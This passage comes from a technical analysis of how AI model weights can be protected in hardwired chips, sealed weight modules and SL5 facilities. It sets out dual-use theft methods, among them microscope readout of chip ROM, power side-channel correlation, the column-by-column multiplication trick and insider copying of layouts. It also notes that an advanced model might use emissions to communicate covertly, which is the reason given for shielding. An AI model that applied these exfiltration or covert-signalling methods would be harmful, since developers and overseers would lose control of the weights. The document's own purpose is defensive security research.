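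Supporters of hardwired chips reply that companies replace their models less often than developers release new ones. A business that has tested a model and built products around it may keep it for months or years. The Next Platform adds that users can become attached to a model, citing the complaints when OpenAI moved its customers to GPT-5. In March 2025, Wang and colleagues predicted that base models would improve only gradually because training already used nearly all the available data. They expected new base models to be necessary only every few years, with adapters covering the changes in between. That prediction was doubtful then and looks worse now, since developers have continued to find large improvements through other kinds of training.

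A better reply is that changing the masks is cheap. Paresh Kharya, a vice president at Taalas, says that training a model costs 100 times as much as getting a customised chip for it in reasonable volumes. RAND cited a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, so a customised chip for it would cost less than $1 million. HNLPU's figures are higher, at $44 million for a complete update of 16 chips, or about $2.8 million per chip. The masks are still a minor expense for a company that needs many chips. A $2.5 million set adds $250 to the cost of each chip if the company makes 10,000, but only $2.50 if it makes a million.

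New masks don't update the chips already in use, though, so the owner has to buy new chips. If a company keeps each model for a year and the chip arrives two months after the weights, the company can use the chip for ten months. It has 36 months to recover the price of a GPU that it keeps for three years, so it has to recover the price of the hardwired chip 3.6 times as fast. If HC1 really costs a twentieth as much to build for the same output, this is easy. If the advantage is closer to the factor of three in the token costs, it may not be enough, depending on how long a working life those costs already assume.

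Adapters can extend that life by teaching the model a new task or correcting an unwanted behavior, but they are much less likely to make an 8-billion-weight model competitive with a newer, larger one. Li suggests a compromise: hardwiring 60% to 70% of the weights and keeping the rest in SRAM, where the owner can replace them. Li estimates that this would preserve 70% to 80% of the energy savings. However, SRAM takes up far more space than ROM, so the chip would have to be larger or the model smaller.

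The objection is strongest for frontier models, where customers pay for the newest capabilities and each model needs dozens of different chips. It is much weaker for a small model with a fixed job, such as one that recognizes spoken commands in a car. The carmaker can test it once, order a million identical chips and use it for years. Cloud companies could use hardwired chips for their most popular stable models and keep GPUs for everything else, much as AMD seems to intend.

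### Who claims that hardwiring protects the weights

AMD's announcement covers performance and efficiency and doesn't mention protecting weights. Bajic's launch post is about speed, cost and power. Wang and colleagues mention privacy, but they mean that the user's data stays on the device.

Li estimates that hardwiring raises the cost of extracting a model from $2,000 to more than $50,000. The higher figure is the cost of having specialists take the chip apart and photograph its layers. It is based on equipment prices and earlier work on other chips, not on an attack on a hardwired model. Li also warns that someone who records the chip's power use over millions of cycles might recover the weights for less money, because the weights never change. For frontier models, Li recommends further protection, such as physical unclonable functions (PUFs).

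A thief could also try to steal the weights from the chip designer or the factory, which both handle them as wiring patterns. Those patterns are a complete copy of the model for anyone who knows how the chip encodes its weights. With HNLPU, the patterns would be spread over 16 sets of masks. A single stolen chip would hold only a sixteenth of the model, but the designer and the factory would have all 16 sets.

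## Reading the weights back out of a chip

A hardwired chip stores its weights as a physical pattern that is visible under a microscope. *Notes on the Pentium's microcode circuitry* (2025) includes close-up photographs of such a pattern in an Intel processor's read-only memory. A laboratory can open a chip's package, strip the chip down to the layer that holds the data, photograph that layer and convert the pictures into bits. The published cases involve memories far smaller than a language model, but they give some idea of the work required.

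### ROMs that researchers have read

*Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (Koppe, Kollenda and colleagues, 2019) describes how a team read an AMD processor's microcode, the built-in instructions that the chip uses to carry out complex commands. The chip was made on a 130-nanometre process, and its microcode ROM had three blocks of 30 kB each. The team photographed the ROM with a scanning electron microscope. Each bit was a vertical connection on either the left or the right of its cell, and image-processing software turned these positions into ones and zeros. The team estimated that imaging and analysing the whole processor would have taken several months.

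Kollenda, Koppe and colleagues (2018), in *An Exploratory Analysis of Microcode as a Building Block for System Defenses*, worked from the same pictures and had to find out which physical location belonged to which address before they could interpret the bits. Tracing the addressing circuits through several layers was infeasible, so the team ran pieces of microcode on a working processor, simulated the pieces they had read from the pictures, and looked for matching results. They found 54 matches and used them to work out the ordering rules. Matching locations to addresses took most of their effort. Dust had also hidden parts of the ROM, and some of the bits they could see may have been wrong.

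The best evidence on cost comes from a master's thesis, *Reverse engineering and analytic code extraction* (Lanieri, 2019). Lanieri read the ROM of an unnamed high-security chip during an internship at Texplained, a French chip-security company. The work took less than three months and cost roughly €30,000, including equipment and expertise. Lanieri had no previous experience of reverse engineering. The thesis gives the size of the ROM as 104 kB, although the four memory banks it lists add up to twice that. The contents were encrypted, so Texplained's engineers had to reverse engineer the entire processor to find the decryption circuit. They had almost finished when Lanieri wrote the thesis.

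Reading the weights out of HC1, the Taalas chip with Llama 3.1 8B built in, would take much more work. Even at 3 bits per weight, it holds 24 billion bits, over 14,000 times as many as the larger figure for Lanieri's ROM. Its features are also much smaller. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering and found that published work on imaging chips mostly covers processes from 180 down to 28 nanometres. Only four papers dealt with 22 nanometres or below, and HC1 uses a 6-nanometre process.

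The best laboratories can probably do more than the published record shows. The equipment costs millions of dollars, and according to Karadağ and colleagues, it is used mainly for national security and supply-chain checks, where people have little reason to publish. Small features don't prevent imaging, because modern electron microscopes can resolve details below one nanometre, according to Lanieri.

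### How long one chip would take

HC1 has an area of 815 mm². With pixels 10 nanometres wide, a picture of one complete layer contains

$$\frac{815 \times 10^{12}\ \text{nm}^2}{(10\ \text{nm})^2} \approx 8.2 \times 10^{12}\ \text{pixels}$$

At 10 million pixels per second, taking the picture would require about nine days. That speed is an assumption, and it allows the microscope only 100 nanoseconds per pixel. Other reasonable assumptions change the answer considerably:

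| Assumptions | Pixels per layer | Time per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nm pixels, 10 million per second | 8.2 trillion | 9 days |
| The same, with neighbouring pictures overlapping by 20% in each direction, as Lanieri's did | 12.7 trillion | 15 days |
| 5 nm pixels, 10 million per second | 33 trillion | 38 days |
| 10 nm pixels, 1 million per second | 8.2 trillion | 94 days |

The finest wires in a process like HC1's are about 20 nanometres wide, so 5 nm pixels may be necessary if the weights are in the lowest layers. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that good images of the contact layer, which joins the transistors to the wiring, cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer. If the extra cost came entirely from longer imaging, nine days would become five months. But microscopes that scan with dozens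 of beams at once, which biologists use to map brain tissue, are much faster than single-beam ones.

Taalas says it changes only two layers to build in a different model, so an attacker who already understood the rest of the chip might need to image only those two. One microscope could image both in under three weeks, at nine days per layer. The images would take up about 16 TB at one byte per pixel, which fits on a single large hard disk. Lanieri mentions that a focused ion beam, another instrument used on chips, rents for €120 an hour. At that price, imaging one layer would cost about €27,000.

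Preparing the chip and interpreting the pictures would probably cost more than taking the pictures. Removing layers evenly across 815 mm² is difficult, and a mistake destroys the sample. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that perfect results require several copies of the same chip and that people will still have to correct the software's output by hand. Software trained on pictures of one chip often works poorly on another. But a customer can buy more copies, and a ROM should be easier to read than ordinary circuits because it repeats the same few shapes billions of times.

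A thief who wants a model also doesn't need to read every bit correctly. If one bit in 10,000 were wrong, HC1's weights would contain 2.4 million errors. That many errors would ruin a computer program, but neural networks tolerate them much better. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (2025) cites experiments in which models were quite resilient to flipped bits in their weights. The thief could also repair some of the damage with further training.

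### From pattern to weight

Misinterpreting the pattern damages the copied model far more than misreading a few bits. The thief has to know which shape stands for which number, which matrix each number belongs to, where in that matrix it goes, and the scaling factors for the rounded weights. If the thief used the wrong rule for ordering the rows, the model would produce nonsense even if every bit were read correctly.

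Kollenda and colleagues solved a similar problem by comparing their readout with a working processor. Someone attacking a hardwired model could do the same with a second chip, but starting with an HC1 might work better. The attacker could image it, compare the pattern with Meta's published weights and work out how Taalas encodes them. If a later chip had the same base design and a secret model in its two custom layers, the same encoding rules should apply. A manufacturer could change the encoding for each model, but would then lose some of the advantage of reusing the rest of the chip.

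A model spread over many chips takes proportionally more work to read out. Taalas's next generation would need 34 different chips for DeepSeek R1. Imaging two layers of each would take one microscope about 640 days at the basic speed, or ten microscopes about two months. The thief would also need at least one copy of each chip.

These figures make Li's estimate of more than $50,000 for extracting a hardwired model look like a minimum. Extracting the contents of Lanieri's far smaller ROM cost more than half as much. A few hundred thousand to a few million dollars seems more likely for HC1, assuming the thief can rent the equipment. That is still far less than the cost of training a frontier model.

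### Listening to a chip while it runs

An attacker can also leave the chip intact and measure its power use or electromagnetic emissions. Suppose the attacker knows the inputs to a multiplication and wants the weight. For each possible weight $w$, the attacker predicts how the power should rise and fall over many inputs, usually from the number of ones in the binary result. The best guess is the weight whose predictions fit the measurements most closely:

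$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_{w}\ \text{corr}\bigl(H(w\,x_t),\ P_t\bigr)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input for measurement $t$, $P_t$ is the measured power, and $H$ counts the ones. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values to try.

CSI-NN, a 2019 study by Batina and colleagues, recovered both the architecture and the weights of small networks this way. The networks ran on microcontrollers, simple chips that do one multiplication at a time. Early attacks on AI accelerators were much more limited. The survey *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021) describes one that targeted twenty weights and another on circuits with a three-by-three grid of arithmetic units. In another experiment, the attackers recovered only the architecture and trained a substitute network, which was 1.1% to 26.2% less accurate than the original. *Power-Based Attacks on Spatial DNN Accelerators* (2021) notes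 that the attack on twenty weights targeted an accelerator with a single arithmetic unit, while commercial accelerators have many.

Later attacks worked on commercial hardware. *BarraCUDA* (2023) recovered weights and biases (constants that a network adds to its sums) from an image-recognition network on a small GPU made for devices such as robots and cameras. TPUXtract, from North Carolina State University, recovered the architecture of full-sized image networks running on Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator, with more than 99% accuracy, but did not recover their weights. A language model's architecture is much less valuable than its weights, and companies often build on published designs.

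The evidence on language models is still preliminary. *Kraken* (2026) detected emissions from an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a powerful consumer GPU, while it ran a language model. The emissions were detectable in the far field, beyond the chip's immediate surroundings. *Kraken* presents this as a proof of concept and describes the extraction of language-model weights as unexplored. It also notes that an attacker may not need every weight. If a company has retrained only a few layers of a public model, for instance, a thief needs only those layers.

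A hardwired chip does so many multiplications at once that each is hidden among the others. At 17,000 tokens per second, HC1 performs about $8 \times 10^9 \times 17{,}000 \approx 1.4 \times 10^{14}$ multiplications per second, or roughly 140,000 per clock cycle if its clock runs at 1 GHz. The number of measurements an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of simultaneous multiplications, so an attack that takes 1,000 measurements on a microcontroller would take about 140 million on HC1. But at one measurement per token, collecting them would take a little over two hours.

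Extracting a whole model this way would still be difficult. The chip multiplies each input by thousands of weights simultaneously, and a reading of its total power can't easily separate them. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) cites an attack on a highly parallel accelerator that worked on filters with one input and one output channel, but became more complicated with just two. An attacker can choose the pixels that enter an image network, but a language model converts each token into numbers using its own secret weights, so the attacker doesn't know the inputs to the first multiplication. The attacker's errors in one layer would also spoil the predictions for the next.

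For now, a side-channel attack on a model like HC1's looks harder than imaging the chip. But it would be cheaper if it worked, and because the weights never change, the chip's owner can keep recording measurements for as long as the attack requires.

### The factory has a copy

Someone inside the supply chain could copy the layout file instead of imaging the chip under a microscope. The layout passes from the chip designer to a mask shop, which may belong to the chip factory, and then to the factory. The file has none of the dust or missing connections that can appear in microscope images. A factory that had made the public Llama chip could also compare the chip's layout with Meta's published weights and learn how the layout encodes them.

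If Taalas can deliver cards two months after it receives the weights, these companies would have the model, in the form of the chip's layout, before any customer can buy the chip. Physical copies also accumulate, because the factory keeps the masks for repeat orders and some chips fail their tests. A chip with one broken transistor can still hold billions of readable weights, so the developer would have to ensure that every rejected chip is destroyed.

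A factory that hardwires a model into a chip has the weights from the outset. A factory that makes ordinary accelerators never sees them, and a malicious one would have to sabotage the chip to get them, which is slow and risky. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* describes this kind of sabotage for chips that include a radio transmitter. A hidden circuit reads the weights from memory and gradually leaks them through the radio signal. At 1,000 bits per second, a model with 8 billion 4-bit weights would take about a year to leak.

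### What the defences cost

*Camouflage* makes the layout misleading. Lanieri describes logic gates that look like one circuit but work as another because the designer added dummy connections or changed the doping, the impurities that control how silicon conducts. A ROM could also store its bits in the doping, so every cell would look the same in ordinary images. Some microscope techniques can reveal doping, but *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) expects getting good images of a whole chip this way to be costly and difficult.

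Factories dope the silicon before they add the wiring, so camouflaging a hardwired chip through doping would prevent the manufacturer from making unfinished wafers in advance and adding the model in the upper layers, as HNLPU's designers propose. Chips for each new model would then take longer to make. Dummy connections avoid this problem but take up space, and HC1 is already about as large as a chip can be. Camouflage also can't hide the model from the factory, which needs the true design to make the chip.

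*Encrypting the weights* with a key held on the chip slowed Texplained's engineers, and would hide the weights from a factory that never received the key. But it removes much of the reason for hardwiring, because the chip must decrypt each weight and then use a general multiplier. To match HC1's speed, the chip would have to decrypt about 68 TB per second, which would take roughly 3,000 of the engines that Naskar designed for small devices.

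*Scrambling* adds much less overhead. A hardwired chip could use a lock like LLA, which keeps the weights in a secret order even while the model runs. But LLA has not been tested against a well-funded attacker, and partial shuffling leaves most of the model readable.

Attackers can also target the key. In August 2026, *World-First SEM-based Recovery of Crash EDR Data from the EEPROM* reported the recovery of crash data from a car's badly damaged airbag module with an electron microscope. The data was in EEPROM, a rewritable memory that keeps its contents without power and could also hold a key. A physical unclonable function (PUF) would help less here than in an ordinary chip. All chips made with the same masks have the same scrambled weights and need the same key, so each chip's PUF would have to unlock that shared key. Extracting it from one chip would expose the model on all of them.

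*Split manufacturing* uses an advanced factory to make the transistors and lower wiring, and a trusted factory to add the upper layers, which contain the weights. It would suit HNLPU well, because the trusted factory could add the upper wiring without the most advanced equipment. However, the two factories' processes would still have to match precisely, and shipping half-finished wafers between companies adds delays, damage and disputes over who caused a defect. Split manufacturing protects the weights only until the chip is complete, so it doesn't stop a customer from using a microscope to read them from the finished chip.

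### Which attackers could do it

Attackers in RAND's two lowest classes, OC1 and OC2, almost certainly could not read the weights out of a chip like HC1. The OC2 budget of $10,000 is less than a third of what Lanieri's small ROM cost. An OC3 group, with up to $1 million and ten professionals, could probably read a model from a chip made in an older process, such as Li's 28-nanometre design. The group would need access to a specialist laboratory and some luck to read a 6-nanometre chip.

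OC4 attackers have up to $10 million, 100 people and a year, which should be enough to read the weights out of a single-chip model and possibly one spread over dozens of chips. OC5 attackers could very likely do both. Camouflage and scrambling could raise the cost substantially, but there is little reason to think they would stop a state that had bought the chips. A tamper-detecting enclosure around the chip might be more effective, if it could destroy the secret before anyone reached it.

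Budget hardly matters for an OC3 insider at the designer, mask shop or factory, because one employee with access to the final layout could steal the whole model.

Hardwiring helps most against attackers who come in over the network. Even an OC5 team that takes full control of a server full of hardwired chips finds no main weight file to download, and has to attack the developer, the supply chain or the chips themselves. Stealing the weights from a finished chip also takes time, so if the chip took two months to make and a customer needs six months to read it, the stolen model is at least eight months old.

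## Sealed modules that hold the weights and run the model

A secure weight module (SWM) would keep a model's weights in erasable memory, inside an enclosure that detects intruders, much as a hardware security module (HSM) protects cryptographic keys. The module could then destroy the weights when someone opens the case. A hardwired chip can't do this because its weights are part of the silicon.

### From signing with a key to running a model

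IBM introduced the first hardware security module (HSM) in the late 1970s, according to *The Evolution and Limitations of Hardware Security Modules* (2023). A modern HSM is a card or box with a small processor, protected memory and sensors. If a bank keeps its signing key in an HSM, an intruder who takes over the bank's computer can request signatures while the access lasts but can't steal the key, because it never leaves the HSM.

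AI companies can already use HSMs in a more limited way. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partners, recommends encrypting stored weights and keeping the decryption keys in an HSM. The HSM then protects a key of perhaps 32 bytes, but another machine still has to decrypt the weights to run the model. A secure weight module would instead run the model inside the module itself.

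A model with a trillion 4-bit weights takes up 500 GB, about 16 billion times the size of the key. Signing also takes little computation. *AI Security Priorities*, the agenda that describes the module, says HSMs contain relatively simple cryptographic circuits, whereas the module would need what is effectively a full GPU.

The GPU also produces far more heat. An HSM card typically draws a few tens of watts, so its maker can embed the circuits in solid resin. An H100 draws up to 700 watts and needs a steady flow of air or liquid. The designer has to guard every cooling channel through the enclosure against probes.

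A language model's answers also always reveal something about its weights, however secure the module is. Cryptographers designed signature schemes so that signatures reveal practically nothing about the key, and decades of proofs support this, but no comparable theory exists for language models.

### Inside the module

The agenda proposes a chip that can only run transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The chip would hold the weights in write-once memory and use a separate area of memory for prompts, intermediate results and outputs. Fixed pathways between the two would keep the weights out of the second area.

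Removing the instruction that copies data would not be enough, because an attacker can also read weights by multiplying. Suppose the attacker can choose the input to one layer and see its raw output:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2 & 5\\ 3 & 7\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\ 3\end{pmatrix}$$

For a weight matrix with two columns, an input of (1, 0) gives the first column as output, and an input of (0, 1) gives the second. Recovering a whole matrix with 4,096 columns would take 4,096 such requests, which an AI chip would process in well under a second.

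The module therefore can't let outside software call "multiply" freely. It also has to fix the order of the operations, so that only tokens go in and nothing comes out until the last layer has finished. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of theft a composition attack, because the attacker combines operations that are each permitted.

Banks have had the same problem with their hardware security modules (HSMs). In 2003, Mike Bond and Piotr Zieliński of the University of Cambridge showed that someone with access to a bank's HSM could find a customer's four-digit PIN in about 15 guesses instead of the intended 5,000. The attacker doesn't have to open the module, only change a table that it accepts as an ordinary part of a PIN check.

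The agenda adds several protections inside the chip. Each component would get fixed time slots on the shared data connection, so that delays reveal nothing about what the others are doing. The chip would check a cryptographic tag on memory addresses to detect forged ones, and would block jumps to unexpected places in a program. A separate monitor would raise a fault if the chip did anything other than valid inference. Because the monitor is separate, a bug in the main processor should not disable it. But if the designers mistakenly class a dangerous operation as valid, the monitor will allow it.

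According to the agenda, even the most advanced TEE systems depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. The module would omit most of these components, which is probably the proposal's greatest advantage against attacks over the network.

### Loading the weights

Before sending the weights, the developer would check the module's attestation, as with a TEE. Every firmware update changes the measurement in the attestation, so the developer has to approve the new version and withdraw approval for the old one. Withdrawing approval quickly is safer, but then modules that haven't updated can't get their weights.

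The agenda also asks who should create, hold and replace the keys, and suggests that the module may need an arrangement that relies less on the hardware vendor than TEEs do. One option is to split the key. Two custodians can each hold a share, $k_1$ and $k_2$, with

$$k = k_1 \oplus k_2$$

If $k_1$ is random, neither share on its own reveals anything about $k$, so a thief would have to rob or bribe both custodians. Thiergart and colleagues suggest split keys as one way to prevent any single employee from authorising sensitive operations on the weights. But splitting the key that unlocks the weights doesn't help if someone steals the vendor's signing key, because both custodians could then unknowingly approve a fake module.

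### Detecting intruders, and what FIPS 140-3 covers

HSM makers often wrap the circuits in a mesh of fine wires. Drilling through the mesh breaks a wire or causes a short circuit, and the device then erases its keys. Other sensors check for abnormal temperatures, partly because extreme cold can preserve data in memory after the power goes off. A battery keeps these sensors running when the device is unplugged.

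Erasing weights takes longer than erasing a key. At the H100's memory speed of 3.35 TB per second, overwriting 500 GB would take about 0.15 seconds, provided the power stayed on. The module could instead keep the weights encrypted in its memory and erase only the key, but it would then have to decrypt the weights every time it read them. At the H100's speed, this would need about 150 of the decryption engines that Naskar designed for small devices. Decrypting at that rate is possible, but it would use chip space and power.

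The existing standard for such devices is FIPS 140-3, which the US government published in 2019 for modules that perform cryptography. It has four levels. Level 2 requires that tampering leave visible evidence, such as a broken seal. At Level 3, a module must erase its secrets if someone opens a cover, and at Level 4, it must detect attempts to get in from any direction.

*AI Security Priorities* calls FIPS 140-3 a useful start but notes that it was not explicitly written with state attackers in mind. A certificate shows that a laboratory tested the device against a list of requirements, not that the device would withstand OC5, RAND's top class of attacker. The agenda calls for a stricter specification that covers sophisticated physical attacks, electromagnetic emissions and power analysis. Laboratories would also need new tests, since FIPS 140-3 is designed to protect keys and similar secrets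 rather than hundreds of gigabytes of weights in constant use.

Thiergart and colleagues rely on FIPS 140-3 Level 3 for the devices that encrypt traffic between buildings. They note that US government contractors can get equipment certified by the National Security Agency to a higher standard, and they leave open whether Level 3 is enough.

### What a proof could establish

It may be possible to formally verify a simple chip, which means proving mathematically that its design has some property in every possible case. Testing can't establish this, because a chip with a million bits of memory has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible states, too many to test. According to the agenda, formal verification is probably impractical for ordinary processors, which have billions of transistors and complicated designs, but a dedicated inference chip with few instructions is a "potentially more tractable target".

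It is not obvious what the designers should prove. They can't show that the output is independent of the weights, because a model whose output didn't depend on its weights would be useless. They could try to prove that the device reveals nothing beyond its answers. Let $f_W(q)$ be the answer that a model with weights $W$ gives to prompt $q$, and let $O_W$ be everything an outsider can observe on the module's connections, including the timing. The property is then

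$$f_W(q_i)=f_{W'}(q_i)\ \text{for all } i \;\Rightarrow\; O_W(q_1,\dots,q_n)=O_{W'}(q_1,\dots,q_n)$$

If two sets of weights give the same answers to a series of prompts, the module must behave identically with either set. The multiplication trick above would violate this requirement, because two models can give the same answers and still differ in the first column of some matrix.

Such a proof would apply to the design and not to any particular chip, so it wouldn't rule out a circuit that a factory could add. It would cover radio emissions and power use only if the designers included them in $O_W$, and these are hard to describe exactly. In practice, a team would probably verify only a few critical parts, such as the separation of the two memory areas.

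### How far off the module is

Nobody has built a secure weight module, so nobody can yet measure how much performance it would lose. The agenda sets a target of less than 10%, and an operator who lost the full 10% would need about 11% more hardware to produce the same output. It predicts that the accelerator's design will limit performance more than the security features will. That seems likely, because a new inference chip would have to match GPUs that NVIDIA has improved over many generations.

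The agenda cites estimates of 18 months to 4 years of development "from leading firms" for tamper resistance against states. The figure comes from a five-page chapter in *Trends in Data Protection and Encryption Technologies* (2023), a book that reports the results of a 2022 Swiss study. Four years from that study would end in 2026, so the estimate is a weak guide to how long it would take to protect a device with a GPU inside. The agenda itself describes the complete module as "several years away" from production.

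The module came eighth in importance but did poorly on cost-effectiveness, which the agenda calculated as

$$\frac{\text{average importance}}{\text{average effort} \times (\text{existing efforts} + 1)}$$

The module scored 0.03 despite an importance rating of 35.5, while an online library of security advice scored 2.29 with a rating of 8.75. Each score is the importance rating divided by an effort figure, which works out to about 1,200 for the module and 4 for the library, so the experts expected the module to be an enormous project. Fourteen workshop participants rated importance, and seven other people estimated effort. They assessed a one-line proposal for a "tamper-proof secure enclave", so the ranking isn't an endorsement of the detailed design.

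Several of the agenda's writers disclose a commercial interest in its recommendations. Three work at Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI companies, and two of them co-founded it and own shares. A fourth co-founded Watertight AI, which makes monitoring tools for AI agents. The disclosure links these businesses to specific recommendations, including audits, security standards and public-private investment, but not to the module. RAND had independent reviewers check whether these interests had influenced the recommendations.

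A bigger weakness is that the main endorsements of the idea aren't independent. Dan Lahav and Sella Nevo both helped write the agenda. Nevo was also the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, which recommended this kind of device, and Irregular says that Lahav, its chief executive, was a co-author. In a proposal published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, Nevo also called for a national programme to reach SL5 that would include work on hardware security. These people know the subject well, but their agreement counts as roughly one expert opinion.

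### Putting the weights in a secure building

Until sealed modules exist, developers can secure the building that houses the hardware instead. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities that only run trained models and that would meet SL5. The design divides each facility into strictly separated partitions and uses data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. A data diode can be an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. Since the receiving end has no transmitter, no software bug or stolen password can make it send anything back.

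An inference service receives prompts and returns answers, so if a diode carries the prompts in, the answers need a second path out. An attacker who controls the machines inside could try to hide pieces of the weights in those answers. RAND's design therefore also uses formally verified protocols for communication between partitions.

In RAND's "concept-to-circuit" approach, designers apply the security requirements at every stage, from the facility's purpose down to its circuits. They include only the features the facility needs and use formal methods on the most critical components. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, software that rarely changes and very restricted physical access. RAND recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use.

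RAND says operators can build such centres now with proven technology. But it also recommends starting detailed design and prototyping, so the proposal is not yet a complete design.

### The first SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* covers training and research as well as inference. It is a draft, version 0.1, from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The task force wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, so the draft concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It adds requirements to NIST SP 800-53, a widely used US catalogue of security measures.

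The draft places all machines with direct access to protected weights in "weight enclaves", within a larger network that has no outside connections. Each enclave must fit in one building. Only tested and digitally signed code can run there, and researchers can't type in and run new code. Two authorised people must be present in the secure area at all times.

Thiergart and colleagues require the accelerators in an enclave to have these features:

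- a built-in identity key, and separate key storage that the host computer can't read
- attestation, including checks between accelerators before they exchange data
- memory isolation that the accelerator controls, so that the host can't override it
- encryption on every connection between chips
- tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, which includes the computing cores and the memory
- a check that all code, including the individual operations of a model, carries a valid signature

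The accelerator has to block the host's access to its memory before it decrypts incoming data, and encrypt the results before it restores access. To stop composition attacks, the draft suggests either having firmware enforce an approved sequence of operations, or merging many operations into one larger unit and checking it as a whole.

These rules would give an ordinary accelerator some of the module's protections, but the draft doesn't require a separate device with a fixed set of functions. Current products don't meet the rules. On NVIDIA's Blackwell, for example, memory isolation and code verification depend on the main processor's TEE. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, doesn't require trust in the main processor. Chipmakers have to include such features before they finalise a design, so the task force urges AI companies to negotiate with them early. It lists as an open question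 whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

Outside the chip, the draft requires shielded racks that weaken electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of 10 billion in power. One reason is that an advanced AI model might deliberately use such signals to communicate. Hardware also has to limit how fast data can leave the enclave. The draft doesn't set a number, but the trade-off is easy to calculate. To make a 500 GB model take at least five years to leak, the limit would have to be

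$$\frac{4 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{1.58 \times 10^{8}\ \text{seconds}} \approx 25{,}000\ \text{bits per second}$$

A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries up to 17 bits. The whole enclave could then send out about 1,500 tokens per second, enough for about 30 people receiving 50 each. Better compression would help, and a larger model would justify a higher limit, but a public chatbot with millions of users could not work this way. The task force is mainly thinking of a company whose models do AI research internally and whose most valuable results never need to leave the building.

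The draft suggests removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, or releasing short research plans for weaker models to carry out. Larger transfers between enclaves must be made on encrypted physical media, which may make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

### Models that need many chips

The agenda describes storing the weights in on-chip memory, which is far too small for a frontier model. Wang and colleagues' simulated chip, ROMA, has 288 MB of writable on-chip memory, so a 500 GB model would fill that memory on about 1,740 chips. A practical module would more likely use stacks of memory beside the processor, as GPUs do. The enclosure would then also have to protect the connections between the memory and the processor.

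Even so, the model would need several processors. A single enclosure could surround a whole rack, but NVIDIA's racks of 72 GPUs draw more than 100 kilowatts, and removing that much heat through a tamper-detecting enclosure would be very difficult.

The alternative is one module per processor, with encrypted links between them. VentureBeat reports that each of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs has a link bandwidth of 3.6 TB per second, about the throughput of 160 of Naskar's engines. Blackwell GPUs already encrypt such links, so this looks achievable. Authentication would matter as much as encryption, because these links carry the inputs and outputs of individual layers. An attacker who could get a fake module into the group could use it to send the others inputs like the (1, 0) above and collect their weights column by column.

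### Updates, repairs and suppliers

A module could accept new weights more easily than a hardwired chip, depending on what "write-once" means. If the store locks only until the next full erasure, the developer can load a new model at any time. If the memory physically can't be changed, each new model needs a new module. With either kind of storage, a new architecture may not run, because developers often change how the layers work and the chip supports only a fixed set of operations. Adding an operation could invalidate the proofs and require a new certification, so the module would suit a model that stays in service for a long time.

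Repairs are awkward because opening the enclosure triggers the erasure. Large GPU systems fail often. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 GPUs, and traced almost 60% of them to the GPUs. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 GPUs would have about seven such problems a year. A restart fixes some of these, but operators would still need spare capacity inside the enclosure or have to replace the entire module. After any replacement or false alarm, they would also have to reload the weights, so they would need to keep a copy elsewhere.

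Engineers couldn't inspect a misbehaving module either. The agenda suggests signed error reports and limited diagnostics that don't reveal the weights. These are hard to design because engineers usually want to see the intermediate values in a faulty layer, which an attacker can use to calculate weights. Research into how a model works internally needs direct access to the weights, so it would have to take place on other machines, as would training. A thief might attack those machines instead.

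The factory would never receive the weights, but it could sabotage the chip, as it could an ordinary accelerator. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who can modify a chip during manufacture can bypass all its other security mechanisms. They require tamper protection throughout development and require buyers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. If an attacker altered only one chip, the sample may not include it. US government programmes for trusted chip suppliers could help, but private companies can use them only for government contracts.

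### Compared with a TEE and a hardwired chip

| | TEE on current hardware | Hardwired chip | Secure weight module, if it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Good against remote attackers, poor against a skilled owner | Good against remote attackers, but a well-equipped laboratory can probably read the chip | Good against remote attackers and possibly against states with physical access |
| Binding | Lost if the weights leak | Lost if the weights leak | Lost if the weights leak |
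| Access control | The key server can refuse to start the model | None unless the designer adds it | The module can require permission to run |

A designer could strengthen the module's binding by adding a lock like LLA, which would leave any extracted weights out of order.

The module's main potential advantage is keeping the weights more secret from someone who has the device in hand. This advantage is also the least certain, because it depends on tamper resistance that nobody has yet demonstrated for a device of this size. Against attackers who can't reach the hardware, a TEE in a guarded building may protect the weights nearly as well, and developers can buy the components today.

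Sealing the module doesn't by itself control who can use it. The developer could make the module require a new signed permit every week, which would limit a thief to a few days of use. Honest customers would then depend on the developer to keep issuing permits, as they would with a leased model.

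## Copying a model through its answers

All four designs protect the weights, but a customer can still record the model's answers and train another model on them. Those answers contain much of what the original model has learned. If the device also outputs the model's scores for possible tokens, the customer can learn something about the weights too.

### Calculating weights from token scores

Researchers have copied simple models by querying them since at least 2016, when Tramèr and colleagues extracted decision trees and small neural networks, according to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026). Carlini, Paleka and colleagues were the first to extract precise information about the weights of a commercial language model, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

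They attacked the last layer, which turns a list of $h$ internal numbers, $g$, into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$z = Wg$$

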